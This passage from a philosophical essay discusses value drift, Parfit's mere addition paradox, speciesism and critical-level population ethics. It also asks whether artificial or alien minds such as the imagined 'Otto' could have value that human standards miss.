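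The second condition can also fail if a standard leaves some pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman called Kay choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. Neither seems better to her. If the two were equally good, adding a seventh day to the holiday would make it the better choice, but even then neither seems better to her. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*.

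Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday. She exchanges it for the course, and then exchanges the course for the six-day holiday. Neither exchange is for the worse, yet she has lost a day at the beach. She could keep losing days in this way until the holiday became so short that the course was clearly better. With a more modest alternative, such as a weekend of painting, she could shorten the holiday even further.

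John Broome applied the idea to Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obedience and Isaac's life can't be weighed against each other, Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and may also reasonably turn back when he gets there. If he does both, he has destroyed his son's trust for nothing and would have done better to stay at home.

Anna risks ending up with something worthless whenever she exchanges one kind of good for a very different kind, such as music for a magnetic sense, and later changes her mind. She can avoid this by accepting only changes that are at least as good, rather than merely not worse, but that would rule out many interesting changes. A milder rule would be never to accept something worse than what she has already given up, which only requires her to keep a record of her past exchanges.

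### Parfit's growing population

The best-known argument of this kind is the *mere addition paradox*, which Parfit presented in *Reasons and Persons*. It concerns how many people there should be.

Imagine a population, A, of 1,000 people whose lives are each worth 100. A+ has the same people with the same lives, plus 1,000 others, somewhere out of reach, whose lives are each worth 40. The extra people have lives well worth living and their existence harms nobody, so A+ doesn't seem worse than A. B has 2,000 people whose lives are each worth 75. It has a higher total than A+ (150,000 against 140,000), a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. It follows that B is not worse than A.

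We can now repeat this step, starting from B. Each round doubles the population and cuts the value of each life by a quarter. After sixteen rounds there are about 65.5 million people, and each life has a value of about 1, which means it is barely worth living. Parfit gave the name *Repugnant Conclusion* to the claim that such a population could be better than one in which everyone flourishes.

The same thing can happen within one life. Suppose Anna can expect eighty years worth 100 each. The clinic first offers her another eighty years worth 40 each, then offers to make all 160 years worth 75 each. After sixteen rounds of offers in the same proportions, she will live for more than five million years, each barely better than nothing. She never exchanged a good life for a poor one in a single step, but many people would prefer the original eighty years.

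The argument depends on the assumption that enough small goods can outweigh any large one. It doesn't need small steps, since we could add five million barely worthwhile years all at once and then level everything down. Dividing the change into sixteen rounds just makes the assumption easier to accept.

Parfit tried to avoid the conclusion in 2016 by proposing that enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, although each extra drab life adds as much value as the last. Thomas argues that these two claims conflict. Suppose Z is a huge drab population, Z+ is a drab population ten times larger, and A is the excellent population. Z+ for certain is surely better than a gamble that almost always yields Z and otherwise yields A, if A is unlikely enough. So the gap in value between A and Z is at most a finite multiple of the gap between Z and Z+. But if every drab life adds the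 same amount, adding enough of them to Z will produce a drab population better than A. Parfit could avoid this only by saying that extra drab lives add less and less value, or that even the faintest chance of A is worth more than any certain gain in drab lives.

### Trust the steps or trust the end?

In *Integral versus differential ethics*, Stuart Armstrong describes two responses to the paradox. Someone who reasons *differentially* finds each step sound and so accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who reasons *integrally* finds the conclusion unacceptable and infers that at least one step must be wrong. Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning about populations. He suspects that philosophers rely too much on differential reasoning because it is easier to break a problem into pieces and apply a simple principle to each. He thinks this is harmful when concepts are unclear, and parodies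 it with a philosopher who clarifies "human life is valuable" until "human life" means an exchange of energy across the membrane of a nerve cell.

The obvious complaint about integral reasoning is that it rejects a step without finding anything wrong with it. Armstrong concedes this in *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, where he calls the rejected step "a relatively arbitrary barrier" and compares it to the paradox of the heap. His readers disagreed about where to put the barrier. One rejected adding the extra people because that increases inequality, and another rejected the levelling. A third accepted the conclusion and said they opposed contraception for that reason.

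Arbitrariness is a less serious fault than it seems. Any voting age is somewhat arbitrary, but a country still has good reason to set one. Armstrong adds that attempts to find a principled fault in one of the steps have led to absurdities of their own. For example, the person-affecting view makes it hard to explain what is wrong with creating a child who will be miserable.

Another complaint is that we can't tell from an inconsistency alone which judgement is mistaken. The steps may be wrong, or the verdict on the end, or both. One reader blamed the inconsistency on people being bad at adding up many small effects, and said they should work out how much better or worse each step makes things before rejecting any of them. The reply in the discussion, which fits what Armstrong says elsewhere, was that these are values and not measurements. The paradox shows that a person holds values that can't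 all be satisfied, and she has to choose which to give up. Deciding how much each step is worth is already part of that choice.

That reply is right about the paradox of populations, where no further fact would settle how many drab lives equal a splendid one. It is less convincing about the self-torturer, who has failed to notice something he already cares about. One reader suggested taking smaller steps when the values we assign to the steps don't add up to the value of the whole. Another pointed out that this helps only if the errors shrink faster than the steps do. If the self-torturer underrates the harm of each of 1,000 steps by 0.01, his total error is 10. If he divides them into 10,000 steps and underrates each by 0.001, his total error is still 10.

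So whether to trust our judgments of the steps or our judgment of the end depends on why they conflict. Someone comparing agony with comfort is less likely to be mistaken than someone comparing settings 612 and 613, so in that case the judgment of the end is the better guide. But nobody can picture five million years of drab existence, and a very alien mind is also hard to picture, so we should be less sure of our verdicts on those ends. For example, a seven-year-old is wrong when she looks directly at the end, adulthood, and finds it dreary.

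### Where should Anna stop?

Armstrong suggests combining the two, so that local tests decide most steps but a global test overrides them if the series goes too far. He was thinking about how to stop an AI system from tidying up human values until nothing attractive was left. Philosophers who write about the self-torturer have proposed several rules that are more definite.

Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point at the start and keeping to it. Michael Bratman defends this advice by arguing that a planner should consider how she will see matters at the end, and that the self-torturer will regret it if he keeps revising his plan. Budolfson objects that at setting 0 nobody knows where the best setting is, because nobody has yet lived with either the pain or the money. He recommends continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best setting, then stopping. With the earlier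 figures, if the man can detect a fall of 5 from his best total, he will stop at about setting 150 with 95 of the possible 100.

In her book *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou proposes that people sort their options into categories, such as terrible and fantastic, and never settle for an option in a lower category than they could have had. The self-torturer may then stop at any fantastic setting, even though he would always slightly prefer the next one. Tenenbaum and Raffman also deny that he has to find the one right place to stop. On their view, he has a goal, a life without serious pain, that no single step will ruin. He may therefore turn down $10,000 for the sake of that goal at any point, but he must do so in time. Similarly, someone surfing the web with a memo to write doesn't have to stop at any particular second, but she won't finish the memo if she never stops.

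These rules work well for the self-torturer, but Anna's treatments may also change her values or use up her backups.

| Rule | Values drift | Traits back each other up | Steps are too small to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original standard can veto any visit | Stops the decline | Works if she tests each treatment on herself as she now is | Fails, because no single visit looks worse |
| Go on until things are clearly worse (Budolfson) | Never stops her | Stops her after the last motive has gone | Stops her a little past the best point |
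| Choose the number of visits beforehand (Quinn) | Limits the decline | Works if she stops before the last motive | Works if she guesses well |
| Stay in the best category (Andreou) | Works only if her original values define the categories | Works if she sees the drop coming | Works if she can tell which category she is in |

Budolfson's rule is the best of these for someone whose values are stable and whose losses come gradually. It is the worst for Anna in the friendship example, because every visit is a gain by the values she holds at the time, so she would never see a reason to stop. The clinic might produce people who have changed so much that they no longer have any lasting concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets such people aside and says that inconsistency may be unavoidable for them.

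Anna could combine the veto with a record. Before the first visit, she writes down what she would be sorry to lose and how much of it she has. Every few visits, someone she trusts compares her with that record instead of with how she was last month. This catches slow losses that don't show up in any single visit. It also lets her accept a temporary loss for a later gain, which a veto on every visit would forbid. In the friendship example, a limit of 9 would allow two visits but not a third, which would take her to about 8.9.

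Anna can't easily grow if she is held to the record. If only her original values count, nothing she learns later can correct them, but if she may rewrite the record after treatment, the drift starts again. She might allow only revisions that she reaches through experience and argument rather than treatment, and make them only after a long break from the clinic. Someone would still have to judge which of her new opinions came from the treatments, and after several of them she may not be the best person to do it.

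## Can a mind have value that human standards miss?

Anna's record protects her because it lists things she already has and would be sorry to lose. Suppose the clinic also starts building new minds, and the first is Otto, who has loved counting from the moment he existed. He has never cared for music, so he has lost nothing, and he has no earlier values that conflict with his present life. Most of what was wrong with the counting pill for Anna therefore doesn't apply to him. We can still ask whether it is good that Otto exists, and whether a world of only Ottos would be worth having.

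By human standards, whether Otto's mind has value depends on whether he has, or cares about, the things humans value. By a wider standard, it has value as long as his life goes well for him. Otto might also find something truly good in counting, even if no human can detect it.

### Taking the side of one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) defended caring about human beings because they are human. He thought human lives matter from the human point of view, and that the universe has no point of view. He therefore rejected both the belief of many Renaissance writers that humans matter enormously in the scheme of things and the belief of some modern writers that they hardly matter. When a woman rushes to a burning building because there are people inside, humans are more important to her than other animals, but she isn't claiming that the universe ranks them higher.

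Critics call favouring humans speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that racists who have to justify themselves usually appeal to something other than race, such as supposed differences in intelligence, and these claims turn out to be false. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. If we replace it with self-awareness or rationality, we have to say why those matter, and we probably prize them because we have them. Williams thought the spread and variety of insects were at least as amazing as anything else in evolution. He admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice, despite his contrast with racism.

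*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) discusses the science-fiction case Williams used to test his view. Aliens who are wiser and better than we are arrive and conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. Williams thought humans could be justified in resisting out of loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group may resist being absorbed by a stronger one. He knew that people have often used such loyalties to excuse lies and violence.

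Peter Singer answered that the courageous choice is to side with whoever does what is right. He thought it fanciful that a fair and far-sighted judge would ever find that removing humans was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but he said that if the judge did, we should reject the instinct to side with our species. Julian Savulescu argued that species membership is arbitrary, since we wouldn't mind much if half of our neighbours turned out to be made of silicon. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which would cover the silicon neighbours too. Savulescu also said that humans could resist the aliens out of self-interest, but Grau points out that this doesn't show that resistance would be morally right.

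Savulescu and Williams also disagreed about where reasons come from. Savulescu thinks that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we care. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her. If Savulescu is right, Otto's life could give humans reasons that they could never reach by deliberating. On Williams's view it couldn't, although deliberation can lead people to reasons far removed from their current motivations. Grau adds that Savulescu's view doesn't count against favouring humans, because we might have a reason to favour them whether or not we care.

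Loyalty may well justify fighting the aliens, but it doesn't show that their lives lack value. A soldier can defend his country without thinking the enemy's children are worthless. Williams thought humans were already disposed to extend sympathy to other animals. So he gives humans a reason to save Anna before Otto, but leaves open how much Otto's life is worth.

### Adding strangers to a happy world

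An online essay defends human values without relying on loyalty. It adapts Parfit's mere addition paradox by specifying what the newcomers are like and having each group of them slightly benefit the people already there.

For example, 1,000 paperclip makers, whose lives are each worth 1, might join 1,000 people whose lives are each worth 100, and raise each human life to 101. If we then move resources to the newcomers until every life is worth 52, the total increases slightly. As in Parfit's version, we can repeat these two steps, here with smaller gains each time, until we have a vast crowd of paperclip makers and a small number of humans, all with lives barely worth living.

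The essay goes through the series with three kinds of newcomer:

- paperclip makers who each want clips of a slightly different size, colour and material, so that none of them benefits from another's work;
- mice or lizards, which feel slightly more pleasure than pain over their lives;
- human beings without sympathy, whom something prevents from harming anyone.

In each case an asteroid then approaches, and there is time to save either the original humans or the newcomers. Everyone has the same welfare, so a person who counts only welfare must save the larger group. The survivors' lives are still worth living, but none of them care about right and wrong.

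The essay concludes that adding lives worth living can make the world worse. We should make the lives of a fixed population go as well as possible, but when we can create new beings, it also matters which kinds exist. A village of people with good lives is better than a galaxy of contented paperclip makers. As evidence that people already think this way, the essay notes that few couples have extra children they would neglect, even if those children would probably have lives worth living.

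The essay's test is whether a being of any species shares humane values such as friendship, knowledge and concern for others, so an alien could pass. A human without sympathy would fail, although Williams would count that human as one of us. New beings needn't hold all of these values or weigh them as humans do, since the essay counts diversity as a good too. The essay therefore needs a threshold for how many shared values are enough, which is the problem raised by the being with nineteen of the twenty components of morality.

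The essay also doesn't recommend forcing human values on anyone. Making Otto pretend to love people wouldn't add any love to the world. If somebody creates Otto by mistake, Otto may still have a claim to a good life.

One reader objected that a paperclip maker could use the same argument to show that the world needs more paperclip makers. The reply was that "morality" means a particular set of concerns, including concern for other people's well-being, and the paperclip maker has different concerns. This is a fair answer about what the word means, but it gives no reason to adopt those concerns to anyone who doesn't already share them, so the essay still defends human values from a standpoint that already accepts them.

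Another reader objected that the argument assumes mice and paperclip makers produce more welfare than humans from the same resources. He guessed that one person has about as much welfare as 100,000 mice. If so, someone who wants to maximise welfare would replace a person with mice only if the person used more food and space than 100,000 mice. On this estimate, a person who uses as much as 10,000 mice produces ten times the welfare they would.

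He may be right about mice, which nobody designed to be happy. The objection is weaker against minds that someone has designed to be as contented as possible and to use as few resources as possible. It also doesn't refute the principle, as the reader partly conceded. However much food mice need, if a world of mice would be worse than a human world with less welfare, then welfare isn't all that matters.

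### Equal welfare, unequal value

*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, a sequel to the essay, rejects protecting human values by giving human welfare extra weight, because this would allow people to hurt animals badly for small human gains. If a unit of human welfare counted a thousand times as much as a unit of mouse welfare, saving Anna a minor inconvenience could justify torturing a mouse.

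Population ethicists have a device that avoids this. A *critical level* is the amount of welfare at which adding a new life makes the world neither better nor worse. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, examine theories that give each species its own level. If humans have the level *h* and mice the level *m*, the value of a population is:

(the sum of each human's welfare minus *h*) + (the sum of each mouse's welfare minus *m*)

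Suppose *h* is 2 and *m* is 7. A new human with a welfare of 10 adds 8, while a new mouse with the same welfare adds only 3. Once both exist, raising either one's welfare by 1 adds 1. As long as the numbers of humans and mice stay the same, the critical levels cancel out and only total welfare matters. This closely fits the online essay, which says we should maximise welfare in a fixed population but care about something else when creating new beings.

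The sequel claims that creating humans with a total welfare of 50 is better than creating animals with a total of 100. With the same levels, five humans at 10 each have a value of 40, and ten mice at 10 each have a value of 30.

The sequel also reports that its own judgements form a circle. A group of happy animals with a total of 100 and a group in pain with a total of −75 seem, together, better than nothing. Replacing the happy animals with humans whose total is 50 seems an improvement. But the humans and the suffering animals together seem worse than nothing. Critical levels can't produce such a circle, because they give each population a single number. Here they imply that the first judgement is wrong. If the suffering group is five mice at −15 each, it counts for −110, and the ten happy mice count for only 30, so the combined value is −80.

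The formula doesn't give humans absolute priority. Fourteen mice at 10 each are worth 42, which is more than the five humans, and enough mice above their critical level will outweigh any human population. For a village of humans to be better than any number of mice, we would have to rank human lives first and count mice only to break ties. Cato and Ishida consider theories that rank one species first and call them speciesist. That label would no longer fit if we ranked beings by their values instead, but we would still have to explain why no number of happy mice could compensate for having one fewer villager.

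A positive critical level can also imply that creating lives in agony is better than creating a larger number of mildly pleasant ones. If the critical level for mice is 7, a mouse with a mildly pleasant life, worth 1, counts for −6. A hundred such mice count for −600, while twenty mice in agony, with lives worth −20 each, count for −540 in total, so creating the twenty is better. Lowering the critical level to zero would avoid this, but then any number of flourishing people would be worse than a large enough number of barely contented mice. Cato and Ishida show that theories with different critical levels for different species always face one kind of problem or the other.

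Most writers who use separate levels do the opposite and give humans the higher one. With *h* at 7 and *m* at 2, the new human adds 3 and the new mouse adds 8. Their usual reason is that humans can care about their lives as a whole, including their past and future. Cato and Ishida answer that a biological difference can't establish a moral claim without a further premise, perhaps that it is valuable for a creature to exercise its characteristic capacities. So the formula can express the view that Anna's existence is worth more than Otto's at the same welfare, or the opposite view, but it gives no reason to accept either.

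### Respecting minds we wouldn't have chosen

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), accepts the kind of conclusion that the online essay finds monstrous. He argues that we have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if it would cost us comparatively little. If we could one day create artificial beings with whatever traits we liked, their lives might be far better than human ones. He concludes that we should then engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. (If people simply stopped having children, nobody would have to die early.)

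What counts as a better life depends on the theory of well-being. If only pleasure matters, a simple mind in constant bliss would have one. If satisfied desires matter, we could build beings whose only wish was to live for one second and then die. The online essay uses this example to make the theory look absurd. But if a good life requires friendship and knowledge, Shiller's successors would have to care about them too. Welcoming these successors would then be consistent with the essay's position, provided that nobody killed existing people to make room for them. The two sides disagree only about successors whose lives are good in ways that leave out most of what humans value.

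People can also have duties towards a mind without thinking its way of life is good. In another essay from the series that discussed slightly wrong values, Carlsmith imagines a sect whose members spend all their money on making paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their gardens. Most people think that what the sect does with its own property is its own business, as they would with a neighbour who collects stamps.

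Carlsmith extends this to aliens. Suppose a man wakes up in a peaceful civilisation that makes paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness. Carlsmith thinks the man should probably leave most of the civilisation alone, even if he could seize the factories and make something more enjoyable. The makers don't want him to interfere, which is itself some reason not to. Carlsmith doesn't think everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, because then a sadist's would count as much as his victim's. But he thinks we should help beings with unfamiliar aims when we'd give up little by doing so, and become the kind of creature that aliens wouldn't be afraid to create.

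These duties apply to beings that already exist. They give Otto a claim against being switched off but don't require anyone to build a second Otto. So Carlsmith's essay is compatible with the online essay's claim that a world of paperclip makers isn't worth creating.

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, wants to create unfamiliar minds for the sake of the future. He hopes people will make friends with artificial minds that have new kinds of desire and joy, and that later generations will hold values he would find baffling. He also hopes to meet aliens who challenge human ideas of what is good. He would rather humanity shared the universe with them than had it alone, even though humans would control less of it.

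Yet Soares also thinks that most minds people might build without great care would leave the universe almost worthless. The two views are consistent if many strange minds would be valuable by human standards but most possible minds would not. His argument resembles Bostrom's claim that people can value things they haven't yet encountered. Soares hopes for strange minds that wiser humans would be glad to have met, so he gives no support to the idea that something could have value that humans could never recognise.

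### Empty, dull or beyond us?

Someone who sees nothing worth having in Otto's life might think that he has no welfare at all, because he feels nothing and nothing is good or bad for him. She might instead think that he enjoys his life but that it contains nothing humans admire. Or she might allow that it contains goods humans can't perceive. Different kinds of evidence bear on each view.

To find out whether Otto has any welfare, we would mainly need to know whether he is conscious, and his behaviour alone can't tell us. Soares imagines a machine that performs random actions and resets time whenever they fail to produce a chosen result. From outside, it would seem to plan brilliantly, although it never thinks. Such a machine is impossible, but the example shows that getting results is different from having experiences.

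Soares also warns against inferring too much from behaviour that other creatures share with us. Suppose what mattered morally was the habit of silently saying "I sneezed" after each sneeze. Dogs sneeze for much the same reasons as we do, but it wouldn't follow that they say anything to themselves afterwards. Similarly, an animal might pull away from a flame as we do but lack whatever further process makes a burn hurt. To tell whether the animal or Otto feels pain, we would have to know what that process is and look for it in the animal's brain or in Otto's machinery.

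In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane on the moral standing of animals and AI systems, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) say that researchers don't know how to test for consciousness or which physical processes it depends on. They also show that the answers could have large moral consequences. If the concern we owe a creature is proportional to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, and an average insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would together count for as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. By a similar argument, any AI system that can deliberate consciously as well as a human would have equal rights.

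Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that all three books adopt principles that seem to require drastically demoting human interests, but then recommend something milder. They let readers decide whether to trust the principles and conclude that humans have greatly overrated themselves, or to find that conclusion absurd and reject at least one of the principles. The online essay takes the second option, using its example of paperclip makers.

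Doubt about consciousness doesn't protect human interests either. In a 2025 blog post, Schwitzgebel borrows the "yayfly" from a novel by Ned Beauman. It is an insect engineered to spend its few hours of adult life in ecstasy. He supposes that each yayfly has a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime, that a farm can produce 100 million a day for the cost of keeping one person alive, and that a human lives for 100,000 days. Over that time the farm would produce 10¹³ yayflies, with as much pleasure as ten million human lives. Even if the chance that yayflies feel anything is only one in a thousand, the farm has an expected value of 10,000 human lives. (Schwitzgebel gives 1,000, but his figures multiply to 10,000.) He suggests to readers who dislike this result that classical utilitarianism, the theory behind it, may be wrong.

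If we knew that Otto was conscious and content, we could study how he lives to find out whether his life contains anything humans admire, such as learning, friendship or caring whether his answers are true. It would be hard to judge fairly, because we might dislike him only for being strange. Schwitzgebel proposes imagining a planet on the far side of the galaxy, with which we will never have any contact, and asking what we would hope for there. Loyalty and self-interest have little to do with such a hope. He thinks most people would want the planet to have beings capable of love, science, art and sport, rather than only bare rock or jungle.

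If that is right, people admire these things wherever they occur, and their preference for them isn't just favouritism towards humans. A planet of Ottos would disappoint most people even if it posed no threat. But we would expect humans to list love, art and sport, so the test can't detect a good that no human has thought of.

The way a deaf person can find evidence of music shows how we might find evidence of such a good. A woman deaf from birth who attends a concert by Anna's choir sees sixty people open and close their mouths for three hours while others sit still and a few cry. She can't hear the music, but she can find out that there is something to hear, because listeners who haven't spoken to each other identify the same bar as the one that went wrong, and strangers agree about which singers have improved with practice. If a community of Ottos agreed in the same way about which counts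 were beautiful and which were clumsy, we would have good evidence that they perceived something we didn't.

We still wouldn't know whether it was worth perceiving, since paperclip makers might agree just as closely about the bend of a wire. Knowing that the Ottos were passionate about counting wouldn't help much either, because the clinic could have built in the passion. The deaf woman has better evidence, because she already knows that the listeners care about many of the same things she does. She knows what dinners and holidays are worth, and the listeners give these up for music.

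John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. The clinic could build a mind that loved motets and counting and ask it which was better. But its builders would also have decided, perhaps without meaning to, how strongly it responded to each. There would be more reason to trust its answer if several such minds, built by people who disagreed about the question, agreed and could explain why in terms of things humans already understand. They could explain less in this way if the good were further from anything in human life.

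We can never rule out hidden goods, so the idea is easy to abuse. A manufacturer could claim them for any mind it wanted to sell, and a rival could claim them for a mind with the opposite tastes. Otto might also be suffering in a way that no human can notice. Without evidence that either is more likely, the chance of hidden goods is no reason to build him. Once he exists, it is a reason to study him before deciding to switch him off, because we could never find out afterwards what his counting had been like.
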